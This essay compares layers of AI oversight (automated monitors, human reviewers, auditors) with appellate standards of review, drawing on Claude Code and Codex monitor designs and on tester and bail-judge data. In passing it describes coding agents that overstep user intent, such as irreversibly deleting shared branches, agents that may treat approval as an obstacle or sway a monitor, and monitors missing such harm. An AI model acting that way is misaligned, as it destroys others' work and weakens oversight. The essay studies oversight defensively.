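# Which layer of AI oversight should defer to which: monitors, human reviewers and auditors

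## The layers of an oversight chain and what it means to defer

AI systems that take actions, such as running commands or moving data, make more decisions than people can check one at a time, so organisations oversee them in layers that together form an oversight chain. An automated monitor, often itself an AI model, assesses the system's actions and flags or blocks some. A human reviewer decides individual cases, with or without seeing the monitor's verdict. An auditor, which may be a person or a body, examines how well the monitor and the reviewers work, usually afterwards and from records.

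The layers will sometimes disagree, and published work seldom settles whose verdict should stand. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications built on language models and found that the literature invokes human oversight without stating which human reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. Courts have long faced the same problem. Appeals courts use rules called standards of review to decide how far to defer to a trial judge's decision. Those rules were developed for judges, so applying them to AI oversight is an argument by analogy, and it is only as strong as the resemblance between a given layer and a court.

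### One command and three layers

A coding agent is an AI model that does programming work by issuing commands on a computer. Suppose a programmer tells one to "clean up old branches", where a branch is a separate line of work in a shared code project. The agent lists the branches on the team's server, picks those that match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this case from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code.

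The monitor decides whether to allow or block a command before it runs. In Claude Code, the monitor is another AI model. Reading files and editing them inside the project don't need its approval, but most other commands do. The monitor first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err toward blocking, then reasons more slowly about any command it flagged. In the original design, it sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor, and withholds the output of the agent's tools because an attacker may have planted instructions there. If the monitor blocks a command, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer alternative. Anthropic's monitor would block the deletion of the branches because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the programmer may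 have meant only the copies on their own machine.

A person comes in later, if at all. Claude Code used to ask its user to approve commands one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the company gave that job to the monitor for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The programmer, now acting as human reviewer, can look at the whole session and remembers what "old" was supposed to mean. The agent waits until the programmer approves the deletion, refuses it or gives clearer instructions.

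Few actions reach a human. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar monitor for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may work freely. The monitor examined the other 720 and denied seven. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue, which left three cases for the user. OpenAI uses a separate agent as the monitor because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat approval as an obstacle. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the monitor takes over reviewing from the user without expanding what the agent is allowed to do.

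An auditor reviews sessions days or weeks later. An auditor might sample last month's sessions, find the branch deletion among them, and ask whether the monitor was right to block it and the programmer right to let it through. Anthropic did something similar with sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded each session again on two scales, the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to separate harm that a user ordered from harm that the agent caused on its own initiative. Because the exercise covered only flagged sessions, it could not find harm that the pipeline had missed. No auditor, internal or external, can restore the deleted branches, but an auditor can press for different rules in the monitor, different training for reviewers, or an agent with no power to delete.

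### How a layer goes wrong

A false alarm is a harmless action that a layer flags or blocks, and a miss is a harmful action that it lets through. Reducing one tends to increase the other. In Anthropic's figures, the monitor's first pass blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and missed 6.6 percent of a small set of 52 actions in which an agent had really overstepped. Adding the slower pass cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. Which balance is better depends on how much harm each error does in a given setting. After a wrongly blocked command, the agent has to try again, but a wrongly deleted branch may destroy a week of a colleague's work.

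In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but misjudged consent. It found something in the conversation that looked like permission and did not check whether the permission covered this particular action. The programmer gave the permission, and so is much better placed to judge what it covers.

When the programmer approves a deletion that the monitor blocked, the programmer's decision overrides the monitor's verdict. Overriding carries a justification burden, which is the work or risk that a reviewer takes on to explain a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may leave a system's output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if the system later turns out to have been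 right. The burden is asymmetric when disagreeing involves more work or risk than agreeing, and a reviewer may then accept a verdict for reasons unrelated to its quality.

### Deference, obedience and agreement

To defer to another layer is to give its verdict weight because that layer reached it, beyond the reasons one can check for oneself. *Deference and Disagreement in Administrative Law* (Dotan, 2019) gives the example of a city council that lets a committee of experts choose the site of a new park, though the council members might have chosen a different site themselves. Suppose the programmer reads the blocked command, sees nothing wrong with it, and lets the block stand anyway because the monitor has a good record with deletions. That record contains nothing about these particular branches, but it is a reason to trust the monitor, and the programmer has let it outweigh their own reading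 of the command.

The two grounds for deferring are knowledge, when the other party probably knows better, and authority, when the decision is theirs to make. Horwitz (2008) separates them in *Three Faces of Deference* while allowing that they overlap. Deference to knowledge should weaken as evidence of mistakes comes in, but deference to authority need not. If the programmer's employer has given its security team the last word on deletions, the programmer has reason to leave that team's decision in place even when fairly sure it is wrong. Horwitz also holds that the party receiving deference should claim it only for decisions reached by a full and fair use of its knowledge or authority. By that test, a monitor's verdict on a command it could only partly interpret has a weak claim to deference, however accurate the monitor is on average.

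Knowledge and authority can also belong to different parties. The EDPS cites the police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using an algorithm that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over what happened to a suspect, but in practice they frequently followed the algorithm and seem to have considered its predictions better informed than their own judgment.

Deference differs from obedience, though the two are easily confused. A person who obeys is bound by an order from someone with power over them, while a person who defers could have decided otherwise, often outranks the party they defer to, and never gives up the choice completely, as Dotan points out. In the running example, the agent is close to obeying, because a blocked command does not run whether or not the agent agrees with the block, while the programmer is deferring if they leave the block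 in place.

Agreeing with someone is different from deferring to them. In Dotan's example, a school principal reads her assistant's plan for a chemistry lab, finds it excellent in every detail, and says she therefore defers to his judgment. She isn't deferring, because she would have reached the same decision anyway. Dotan uses this point to criticize empirical studies that count every agency decision a court upholds as deference, since in some of those cases the judges must simply have thought the agency was right.

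The same objection applies to approval rates in AI oversight. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of the commands they are shown. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many people click without reading, and adds that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. The comparison lends some support to that reading, but most of the commands were probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would have approved those too. The rate alone is therefore not enough to tell how many approvals reflect agreement and how many reflect deference to the agent. The Durham officers' record is ambiguous in the same way.

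If the principal has no time to read the plan and approves it on trust, she does defer, and Dotan calls this avoidance deference. If she reads the plan, dislikes it and still approves it, that is disagreement deference. The difference matters a great deal in an oversight chain because a reviewer who approves a plan unread provides no second opinion, whereas one who forms a view and then yields creates a disagreement that an auditor can find if somebody recorded it. The depth of that disagreement gives some measure of how strong the deference was.

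### Standards of review

A standard of review sets how wrong a decision must look before a reviewing layer may overturn it. An outline from the Ninth Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court for the western United States, describes the traditional scheme, which has separate standards for questions of law, questions of fact and matters of discretion. Under fresh review, which lawyers call *de novo*, the court considers the matter as if nobody had yet decided it. Under clear-error review, it overturns a finding only when firmly convinced that the finding is mistaken. Under abuse-of-discretion review, it overturns a choice only when the choice falls outside the range of reasonable ones. A programmer using fresh review would judge the deletion from scratch and give the monitor's block no weight. Under clear-error review, the same programmer would leave the block alone if they had doubts about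 it but no firm conviction that it was mistaken. The outline lists some cases in which the standard determined the result, and others in which the judges declined to choose a standard because the result would have been the same.

### Which way deference runs

A higher layer of oversight can defer to a lower one. In *Deferring*, a review of a book by the legal philosopher Philip Soper, Schauer (2005) says the book's most striking observation is that people often defer to those below or beside them. Appeals courts defer to trial courts, supervisors to their employees, and one spouse to the other. The highest layer can even be the most deferential. In a naturalization case, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its policy of not reviewing facts on which two lower courts had agreed, absent "a very obvious and exceptional showing of error".

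All these directions occur in an oversight chain. The monitor defers upward when it passes a risky command because the programmer explicitly asked for it. A programmer defers downward by letting a doubtful block stand, and an auditor does so by accepting the programmer's account of what "old" meant. A reviewer who relies on a colleague's earlier approval defers sideways. Designers can also rule out deference in one direction. Anthropic's monitor is meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside address, even at the user's request. A user who insists has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

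The analogy with courts needs care. One reason appeals courts defer on facts is that the trial judge heard the witnesses and so had more information. A monitor like Anthropic's has less information than the programmer, who can read explanations and tool output that the monitor never receives. That doesn't rule out deferring to the monitor, because more information doesn't always lead to better judgment. When Anthropic tried giving the monitor this extra material, it got worse at catching actions that overstepped the user's wishes. The company thinks this was probably because the agent's own framing influenced the verdict. Whether a layer that sees more also judges better has to be measured.

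Schauer also objects that Soper considers deference only from the position of the person deciding whether to defer. Someone designing an institution has to consider how deference affects the institution's decisions. If trial judges systematically make worse decisions than appeals judges, a habit of deferring to them will lead to worse decisions overall, even if it reflects well on each appeals judge, and the designer may have reason to curb it. A company that sets up an oversight chain is in the designer's position, so it cannot leave deference to each reviewer's modesty or confidence.

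### Layers that answer different questions

Layers of AI oversight often deal with different problems, unlike a trial court and an appeals court, which usually consider the same dispute. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for human oversight with at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people check individual outputs and can halt, change or override them before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns across many cases, such as a gradual loss of accuracy, and respond by retraining the system or redesigning the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Overseers who find a risk they cannot deal with can flag it to another layer.

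This does not exactly match the division into monitor, reviewer and auditor. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a human activity, so they would count an automated monitor as supporting technology, not as a separate layer. The monitor and the programmer both belong to real-time oversight, while an auditor's work may be systemic oversight, compliance oversight or both. The layers are also roles, and one person can fill several. The programmer in the example gave the instruction and then reviewed the resulting command, so the programmer knows best what the instruction meant but is poorly placed to check whether it was sensible.

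Deference has a clear meaning only between layers that have answered the same question. The monitor and the programmer both decide whether this deletion should go ahead, so one can defer to the other or override it. An auditor who reviews a thousand sessions and concludes that the monitor blocks too many deletions has not shown that it was wrong to block this one. A compliance officer who discovers that the company kept no record of the deletion has not overruled the monitor or the programmer either.

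## Sort the decisions: facts, rules and judgment calls

When a monitor blocks the deletion of some old branches, it has judged what the command would do, what the company's policy forbids, whether the programmer's request covered the deletion, and whether to block the command or just ask about it. A reviewer may have good reason to trust the monitor on some of these questions and no reason to trust it on others. Appeals courts face the same problem with trial judges, and they handle it by applying a separate standard to each kind of question in a decision.

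Appeals courts can review facts and law separately because trial judges have to separate them first. Under Rule 52 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US federal judge who tries a civil case without a jury must state the facts and the legal conclusions separately. The committee that advises on the rules explained in 1946 that such findings help the judge decide and the appeals court check the decision, and that brief findings on the contested points are enough. If a monitor returns only the word "block", the next layer can't tell which facts, rule or judgment call led to the decision. A short note would be far more useful: the command deletes branches on the team's server, the policy forbids irreversible deletion of shared work without a clear request, and "old" is too vague to count as a clear request.

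### Facts and clear error

In 1975 a committee of four men and one woman chose a recreation director for Bessemer City, North Carolina. The only woman among the eight applicants was a 39-year-old schoolteacher with long experience in community work. The committee hired a 24-year-old man with a new degree in physical education, and she sued. After a two-day trial, a federal judge found that she had been the better candidate and had lost the job because of her sex. The judge understood the job as running many kinds of activities for residents of all ages. The appeals court read the same record and took the job to be mainly about athletics, which made the man the stronger candidate.

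In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court without deciding who had been better qualified. The justices considered both readings of the job plausible and would have been inclined to let either stand if a trial judge had adopted it. They held that when the evidence permits two views, "the factfinder's choice between them cannot be clearly erroneous". Appeals judges who are sure they would have weighed the evidence differently still have to leave the finding alone, unless they are also sure the trial judge made a mistake.

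Part of the reason is that only the trial judge observes a witness's tone and manner, and the U.S. Supreme Court requires the most deference when a finding depends on whom to believe. Even then, an appeals court may find clear error if a document contradicts the witness or the story makes no sense on its face. The Court also gave reasons that don't depend on witnesses. Trial judges find facts constantly and become good at it. Repeating their work on appeal would add very little accuracy at great expense. The parties have already put their effort into persuading one judge, and requiring them to persuade three more is too much. For these reasons, clear-error review also covers findings that rest entirely on documents.

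Before 1985, several appeals courts had held that they did not need to apply the clear-error test to documents, because they could read a written record as well as any trial judge. The committee behind the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure rejected that argument when it amended Rule 52 in 1985. It thought stability and economy mattered more. It expected that if appeals courts took a larger part in finding facts, litigants would respect trial courts less and appeal more often in the hope of a second trial.

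Under clear-error review, the result can depend on who decided first. In *Cooper v. Harris*, a federal trial court and a state court had made different findings. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that each court might hold one of two plausible views and asked only whether the federal court's view was permissible. Reviewers may also stop reading the record. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, Justice Powell agreed with the result but worried that overburdened appeals courts would take the decision as encouragement to apply the standard perfunctorily. The appeals court in that case had at least gone through the entire record. Dotan calls deference by a court that has not done so avoidance deference, and from the outside it looks the same as deference by a court that has.

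Courts defer even more to government agencies that find facts after a formal hearing. Under the substantial-evidence standard, a court upholds a finding if a reasonable person could accept the evidence in the record as adequate support for it. A judge must uphold such a finding even when firmly convinced that the agency was mistaken. An auditor who applied this standard to a monitor would uphold almost any block that had a sensible reason in the log.

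### Rules and fresh review

On questions of law, an appeals court decides for itself. *The Appellate Function and Standards of Review*, a survey of Canadian practice by Rowe, Topan and colleagues, quotes the judge Yves-Marie Morissette's summary of what this means to the reviewer: "I get to decide, period."

Appeals courts decide questions of law afresh because their rulings bind the courts below, and a legal system needs one reading of each rule to treat similar cases alike. Canada's Supreme Court has rejected any suggestion that appeals judges are smarter than trial judges. A ruling on what counts as bias affects everyone who sues afterwards, whereas a finding that one committee was biased affects only the people in that lawsuit. But fresh review repeats work and sets aside what the first decision-maker learned. Rowe and colleagues cite the Canadian judge Robert Sharpe's warning that a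 system with no deference would collapse into a single rank of court. Similarly, if every layer of AI oversight decided every question afresh, only the last layer's verdict would count.

For forty years, US law made a large exception for government agencies. Under the 1984 *Chevron* doctrine, a court that found a statute unclear had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judges thought another reading was better. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and courts must now use their own judgment about what a statute means.

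The government had defended *Chevron* by arguing that agencies know their subjects. The justices answered that many unclear passages have nothing to do with technical knowledge, and that a court can learn from an agency's experience without being bound by its conclusion. The government also argued that deference kept the law uniform. The justices questioned how much it had, and saw no reason to think Congress preferred a uniform reading to a correct one. They also rejected the idea that Congress gives an agency power whenever it writes an unclear sentence, since many such sentences are probably unclear by accident. They thought deference was least appropriate where the unclear passage concerned the limits of the agency's own power.

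After the ruling, an agency's reading of a statute can still persuade a court, especially if the agency was thorough, reasoned well and has been consistent. Congress can still deliberately give an agency discretion, and the court then checks that the agency stayed within its bounds and reasoned properly. Courts also still defer to agencies on facts and policy. The decision therefore narrowed deference only on questions of legal interpretation, and courts still sort questions by kind.

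### Judgment calls and the range of reasonable choices

Some decisions have no single right answer. Rowe and colleagues report that Sharpe describes discretion as a judge's freedom to pick any of several acceptable options. A typical example is whether to accept a document filed a day late. In *Pierce v. Underwood* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the abuse-of-discretion standard to a trial judge's decisions about attorneys' fees under the Equal Access to Justice Act, according to Punch and Jurists' summary.

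A reviewing court can still overturn a discretionary choice, but it has to find something wrong with how the judge chose. In Canada the usual ground is an error in principle: the judge used the wrong test, ignored a factor that mattered or relied on one that did not. A plainly unfit result is also a ground, including in criminal sentencing. If the choice falls within the acceptable range, a second court would only replace one reasonable answer with another at the parties' expense. Rowe and colleagues note that this concern is especially strong in family cases, where repeated litigation can wear down the poorer parent and unsettle the children. The system gives up consistency, since two people in the same position may get different results and neither can complain of an error.

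### Questions that mix fact and rule

In many disputes, the parties agree on the facts and the rule but disagree about whether the facts satisfy the rule. Lawyers call this a mixed question. The standard for reviewing mixed questions was at issue in *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018; opinion on FindLaw).

Lakeridge, a company in bankruptcy, owed a bank more than $10 million and its own parent company $2.76 million. It could get a reorganisation plan approved over the bank's objection only if another creditor agreed, and the parent's agreement did not count because the parent was an insider. A member of the parent's board then sold the parent's claim for $5,000 to a retired surgeon she was romantically involved with, and the surgeon agreed to the plan. The bank argued that he was an insider too.

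The justices divided the problem into three kinds of question. The choice of a test for identifying insiders was a question of law, which appeals judges review afresh. Who did what, when and why were questions of fact. The third question was whether the facts satisfied the test, which by then depended on whether the surgeon had bought the claim as a stranger would have. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS discusses standard of review for mixed questions of law and fact* (2018) excerpts the Court's explanation that the standard for this kind of question depends on "whether answering it entails primarily legal or factual work". Appeals judges should usually decide afresh when a court has to develop a principle that will be useful in later cases, and usually defer when it has to weigh many details that no other case will share. The surgeon's purchase was a matter of details, so appeals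 judges could apply only clear-error review to the finding that he had dealt as a stranger would.

The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Buford v. United States* (2001), where a trial judge had to decide whether a defendant's earlier convictions were connected closely enough to count together at sentencing. The Court thought the trial judge was better placed than the appeals court to see how the individual cases were related. In *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015), a question of law depended on a question of fact. A drug patent used the term "molecular weight", which has three possible meanings, and the trial judge relied partly on expert testimony to decide which one a specialist would understand. The appeals court reviewed everything afresh because it treated patent interpretation as a legal task. The Supreme Court held that it should have reviewed the underlying factual findings only for clear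 error.

Two qualifications in *Lakeridge* matter for anyone borrowing the scheme. First, when constitutional rights are at stake, appeals courts often decide afresh even if the work is mostly factual, as in deciding whether a confession was voluntary, according to the excerpt from the Wisconsin State Public Defender. Second, Justice Sotomayor pointed out in a separate opinion, also reproduced by FindLaw, that the standard of review depends on the legal test. If the courts adopted a different definition of an insider, the mix of legal and factual work would change, and the right standard of review might too.

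### How Canada draws the lines

The leading Canadian case is *Housen v Nikolaisen* (2002). Canadian courts divide questions much as American courts do, but they use different names for the categories and draw some of the boundaries in different places.

| Question | US federal courts | Canadian courts |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Clear error | Palpable and overriding error |
| What the law means | Fresh review | Correctness, which amounts to fresh review |
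| Whether the facts meet the legal test | Usually clear error if the work is mainly factual, fresh review if mainly legal | Civil cases: palpable and overriding error, unless the court can isolate a legal mistake. Criminal cases: correctness |
| Which acceptable course to take | Abuse of discretion | Error in principle, or a plainly unfit result |

A palpable error is one that is easy to see. Morissette compares it to the biblical beam in the eye rather than a needle in a haystack. To be overriding, the error must also have played a significant part in the decision. If a monitor miscounted the branches it was protecting but would have blocked the command whatever the number, its error was palpable but not overriding.

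Rowe and colleagues explain that on mixed questions in Canadian civil cases, an appeals court defers to the trial judge's application of a test unless it can identify a separate legal error, such as a missing element or a wrong principle. A complaint that the judge altered the test while applying it raises a legal question, but a complaint that the right test should have produced a different answer does not. In criminal cases the courts drop this deference, which Rowe and colleagues attribute to the importance of not convicting an innocent person. Both countries therefore review more closely when an error would be especially serious, even though the trial judge's view of the evidence is no worse in those cases.

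The comparison also shows that much of this is a choice. Rowe and colleagues quote the law professor Daniel Jutras, who treats the standard of review as something a legal system can set wherever it likes, depending on which appeals it wants to discourage. A company designing an oversight chain has the same freedom and is less bound by tradition.

### The branch deletion, question by question

What the command would do is a question of fact, and part of the answer is in the command itself. A monitor can work out that it would remove branches from the team's server and that they would be hard to recover. If the monitor reads commands reliably, a programmer with only a vague feeling that it is wrong should accept its finding. Whether the branches contain unfinished work is also a question of fact, but Anthropic's monitor cannot determine this because it isn't shown tool output. The programmer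 can open the branches and look, and so need not defer to the monitor about what is in them. An auditor who arrives weeks later may find the branches gone, and would then have good reason to defer to the programmer's account of them, much as an appeals court defers to the trial judge on how a witness sounded.

Suppose the policy prohibits "destructive actions on shared resources". The monitor treats every branch on the server as a shared resource, but the programmer thinks a branch that nobody else has ever used is not one. Neither should get deference on what the policy forbids. If each programmer's reading stood, the same command would be allowed for one programmer and blocked for another. Whoever is responsible for the policy, perhaps the company's security team, should decide what it means from scratch, and an auditor who notices the two readings should take the question to them.

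The reasoning in *Loper Bright* partly applies here. A monitor's reading of the policy deserves some weight if it is consistent and well explained, but the monitor should not make the final decision on how far its own authority reaches. The agent has an even weaker claim to decide how far its permission extends. But *Loper Bright* rests on a statute that assigns legal questions to courts, and no such statute governs a software company's internal rules. The company may let its monitor settle unclear clauses, but it should do so deliberately, because a vague clause is more likely to be careless drafting than a grant of authority. After a ruling on the policy, somebody must also change the monitor's instructions or retrain it, because it won't read and follow new rulings on its own as trial judges do.

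Whether "clean up old branches" authorised deleting the copies on the server is the mixed question, the kind on which most of the misses that Anthropic examined occurred. Following *Lakeridge*, the answer depends on what sort of work the policy requires. If the policy allows whatever the user intended, the work is factual. The programmer knows what they meant, and both the monitor and the auditor should normally accept it. If the policy requires the user to have named each item before the agent destroys it, the user's intention doesn't matter. The reviewer only has to compare the request with the command, and anyone with the transcript can do that as well as the programmer. Sotomayor's observation therefore has a practical use, because a company that chooses how to define consent also chooses which layer should prevail when the layers disagree about it.

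The Canadian search for a separable legal error helps sort the monitor's mistakes. A monitor may have accepted the request as permission because it weighed this conversation badly, or because it applied the principle that permission to tidy a project covers everything in the project. The second mistake will recur in other sessions, and a reviewer who can isolate it should correct it without deference. As *Teva* shows, interpreting a rule can also depend on facts. If the policy mentions "stale" branches and the team has always used that word for branches untouched for ninety days, that usage is a fact, and the team knows it better than the security office does.

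The monitor has to decide whether to block the command, warn the programmer or ask first, and more than one choice is acceptable. Blocking is safe but wastes some time, asking takes a little attention, and a warning is enough if the company keeps backups. An auditor who would have preferred the monitor to ask should not record a block as an error if the monitor considered what mattered, such as whether anyone could restore the branches. The programmer, unlike the auditor, still has to decide what happens next, and may choose to proceed without thinking the monitor was wrong to be cautious.

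Some actions call for closer review whether they raise a question of fact, rule or judgment. Courts make an exception to their usual deference for confessions and criminal convictions, and a company could do the same for actions that permanently destroy data or expose passwords. A reviewer would then examine facts and consent from scratch, even where the monitor is normally the better judge. The exception has to stay small because too many of these reviews would use up the time that deference was meant to save.

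### How far a monitor resembles a trial judge

The strongest reason for deferring to a trial judge on facts is that the judge saw something the appeals court cannot. *Housen v Nikolaisen* describes the insight of a judge who "has lived with the case for several days, weeks or even months". A monitor has no such advantage over a reviewer, because it saw no live witness and the reviewer can read all the same text in the log.

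That puts the monitor in the position of a trial judge who decided entirely on documents. Courts defer to such a judge too, but their reasons only partly apply to a monitor. The committee behind Rule 52 wanted to protect trial courts' standing with litigants, and a monitor has no comparable standing. Trial judges acquire expertise by finding facts over years, but a deployed model does not ordinarily learn from the cases it decides, so its competence has to come from its training and somebody has to test for it. The Supreme Court also reasoned that the parties had already contested the facts at trial, whereas nobody contests them in front of a monitor or represents the colleague whose week of work is on one of those branches.

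Economy is the reason that holds up best, but its strength depends on who does the second review. A person who rereads a long session spends time that could go to other cases. An appeals court can't hold the same trial again to see whether it comes out the same way, but a company can cheaply rerun a monitor, with the same instructions or different ones, or give the record to another model. Rerunning an unchanged monitor mainly tests whether its verdict is stable, though. If it misinterprets a command, it will probably do so again, so ten identical verdicts may be no more informative than one.

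Monitors also differ from trial judges in how far their mistakes spread, which affects the whole scheme. When one of many trial judges gets a fact wrong, the mistake usually affects only the parties to that case. A single monitor may decide millions of commands, repeating a small misreading wherever the same command appears. Rowe and colleagues mention a proposal to link the standard of review to the reach of the alleged error, with appeals courts stepping in when the consequences are likely to go beyond the parties. By that measure, many of a monitor's factual mistakes would deserve the same review that courts give questions of law. So would its judgment calls. A habit of blocking whenever the case is close works as a policy, even if each block is reasonable on its own. An auditor can therefore defer to the individual choices and still decide afresh whether the habit is a good one.

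The analogy works better between an auditor and a human reviewer. The programmer took part in the session, knew the project and saw things that no log preserves, so an auditor has something like an appeals court's reason to hold back. But the programmer is also an interested party, and no court would let a litigant decide the facts. Following the limits set in *Anderson*, an auditor can accept the programmer's explanation of what "old" meant if it is coherent and nothing contradicts it, but should stop deferring after finding a message from the previous day in which the programmer called one of the deleted branches urgent.

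### Schlegel's case for fresh review

Judges have begun to consider using AI in their own work, which raises the question of how much appeals courts should defer to the resulting rulings. Schlegel's *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions* argues that appeals courts should review afresh every part of a ruling that a trial judge reached with the help of AI, including the findings of fact and rulings on evidence that now receive deference. An appeals court can test a human judge's explanation of how they weighed the evidence, but nobody can inspect a model's weighing in the same way. The model's training data may also have given it biases, and the court cannot examine that data either. Schlegel adds that the usual grounds for deference, such as the trial judge having seen the witnesses and managed the trial, may no longer fully apply.

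Opacity is a weaker argument against deferring to an AI system than it seems. Appeals courts defer most on the credibility of witnesses, even though a trial judge's reasons there are hardest to put into words and impossible to check from the record. They defer because the judge had better evidence than they do. The AI system had no better evidence, so Schlegel's point that the grounds for deference vanish is stronger than his point about the black box.

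His question about deferring to a bot also combines the two grounds for deference that Horwitz separates, authority and knowledge. A program has no authority to decide a litigant's case, because no one has given it that right. There is no general answer to whether people should defer to a program's knowledge. But if a system identifies dangerous commands more accurately than the people who check it, its verdict is evidence, and a reviewer who ignores it will make more mistakes.

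*Anderson* is a close precedent for rulings that someone else helped to write. The trial judge announced the decision, then asked the winning side's lawyers to draft the detailed findings. The appeals court thought this justified closer scrutiny. The U.S. Supreme Court disliked the practice but applied the ordinary standard of review, holding that findings belong to the judge who issues them, even if the judge copied them word for word. The Court was partly reassured because the trial judge had set out the essential findings beforehand, let the other side object, and issued a text that differed considerably from the draft.

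No opposing lawyer challenges an AI draft, which is a reason to be stricter than the Court was. Still, the facts that reassured the justices suggest a middle course between Schlegel's rule and ordinary deference. An auditor could defer to a human reviewer who formed a view before reading the monitor's explanation, or who changed the explanation in substance. The auditor would review a case from scratch if the reviewer simply adopted the explanation, because the reviewer's decision would then not be a second, independent opinion.

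The main objection to fresh review everywhere is the extra work, and Schlegel concedes that it would add to appeals courts' workload and might slow cases down. In an oversight chain, that work is spread very unevenly. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, the monitor examined 720 actions and denied seven. A person could quickly review the seven denials from scratch, but reviewing the other 713 actions would bring back much of the command-by-command approval that the monitor took over from users. The extra work is therefore a strong reason to defer to a monitor's clearances but a poor reason to defer to its blocks, although a wrongly cleared command can do far more damage than a wrongly blocked one.

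Courts accept a similar trade-off because they assume that a second look at the facts would seldom improve the result. Canadian law makes this assumption explicit by presuming that trial judges are competent. The same presumption is not yet justified for a monitor. Whether a second look would improve on a monitor's verdicts depends on how often the monitor is wrong and how often the reviewer would notice, and an organisation can measure both.

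## Measure which layer is more reliable and calculate how much to defer

Anthropic compared its monitor with 1,053 paid professional testers before making the monitor the default in Claude Code in August 2026. The testers worked with the agent in an environment built for the study and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Approving the dangerous command did no damage because it never ran.

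Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers refused 143 and the monitor blocked 937. The monitor stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that the monitor had allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. These counts are enough to calculate how four ways of combining the verdicts would have performed.

| Rule | Dangerous commands stopped | Share of 1,053 |
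|---|---|---|
| The person decides | 143 | 13.6% |
| The monitor decides | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either may block | 943 | 89.6% |
| Both must agree to block | 137 | 13.0% |

If either layer can block on its own, the total rises by only 6 catches from the monitor's 937. Requiring both to agree does slightly worse than relying on the person alone. Having a reviewer judge each block afresh is equivalent to requiring agreement, because a block survives only if the reviewer independently reaches the same verdict. Reviewers who behaved like these testers and gave the monitor's verdict no weight would have lifted 800 of its 937 correct blocks.

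Real reviewers would probably do better than these testers. The testers did not see the monitor's verdict, and a person who knows that a monitor has blocked a command is likely to read it more carefully. They also had no project of their own at risk. More seriously, the study gives no false-alarm rate for any of the four rules, because every command it counted was dangerous. A monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Compared with relying on one layer, letting either layer block a command can only add false alarms and requiring both to agree can only remove them, but these figures don't show how many.

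Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent of those that appeared early to about 5 percent of those that appeared after fifty or more earlier requests. The monitor's rate did not change. The same programmer may therefore be a better reviewer when they see two or three blocked commands a day than when they approve every command by hand.

Anthropic's records of real work support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those under the monitor. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task.

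### Judges who override an algorithm

Bail judges in one large mid-Atlantic city in the United States see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide whether to release or detain a defendant until trial. The algorithm scores the defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and the judge may override its recommendation for any reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations, including more than half of the recommendations to detain.

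A judge might override the algorithm because they prefer to release more people, which is not evidence of skill or the lack of it. The economists therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but cases reached the judges more or less at random, so the economists could estimate these missing outcomes by extrapolating from the judges who released the most people at each level of risk.

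"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90 percent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after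 another defendant whose case they had handled was arrested for a serious violent offence.

Most of the judges therefore did worse than the algorithm despite knowing more about the defendants. Similarly, a programmer may do worse than the monitor even with more information about the session.

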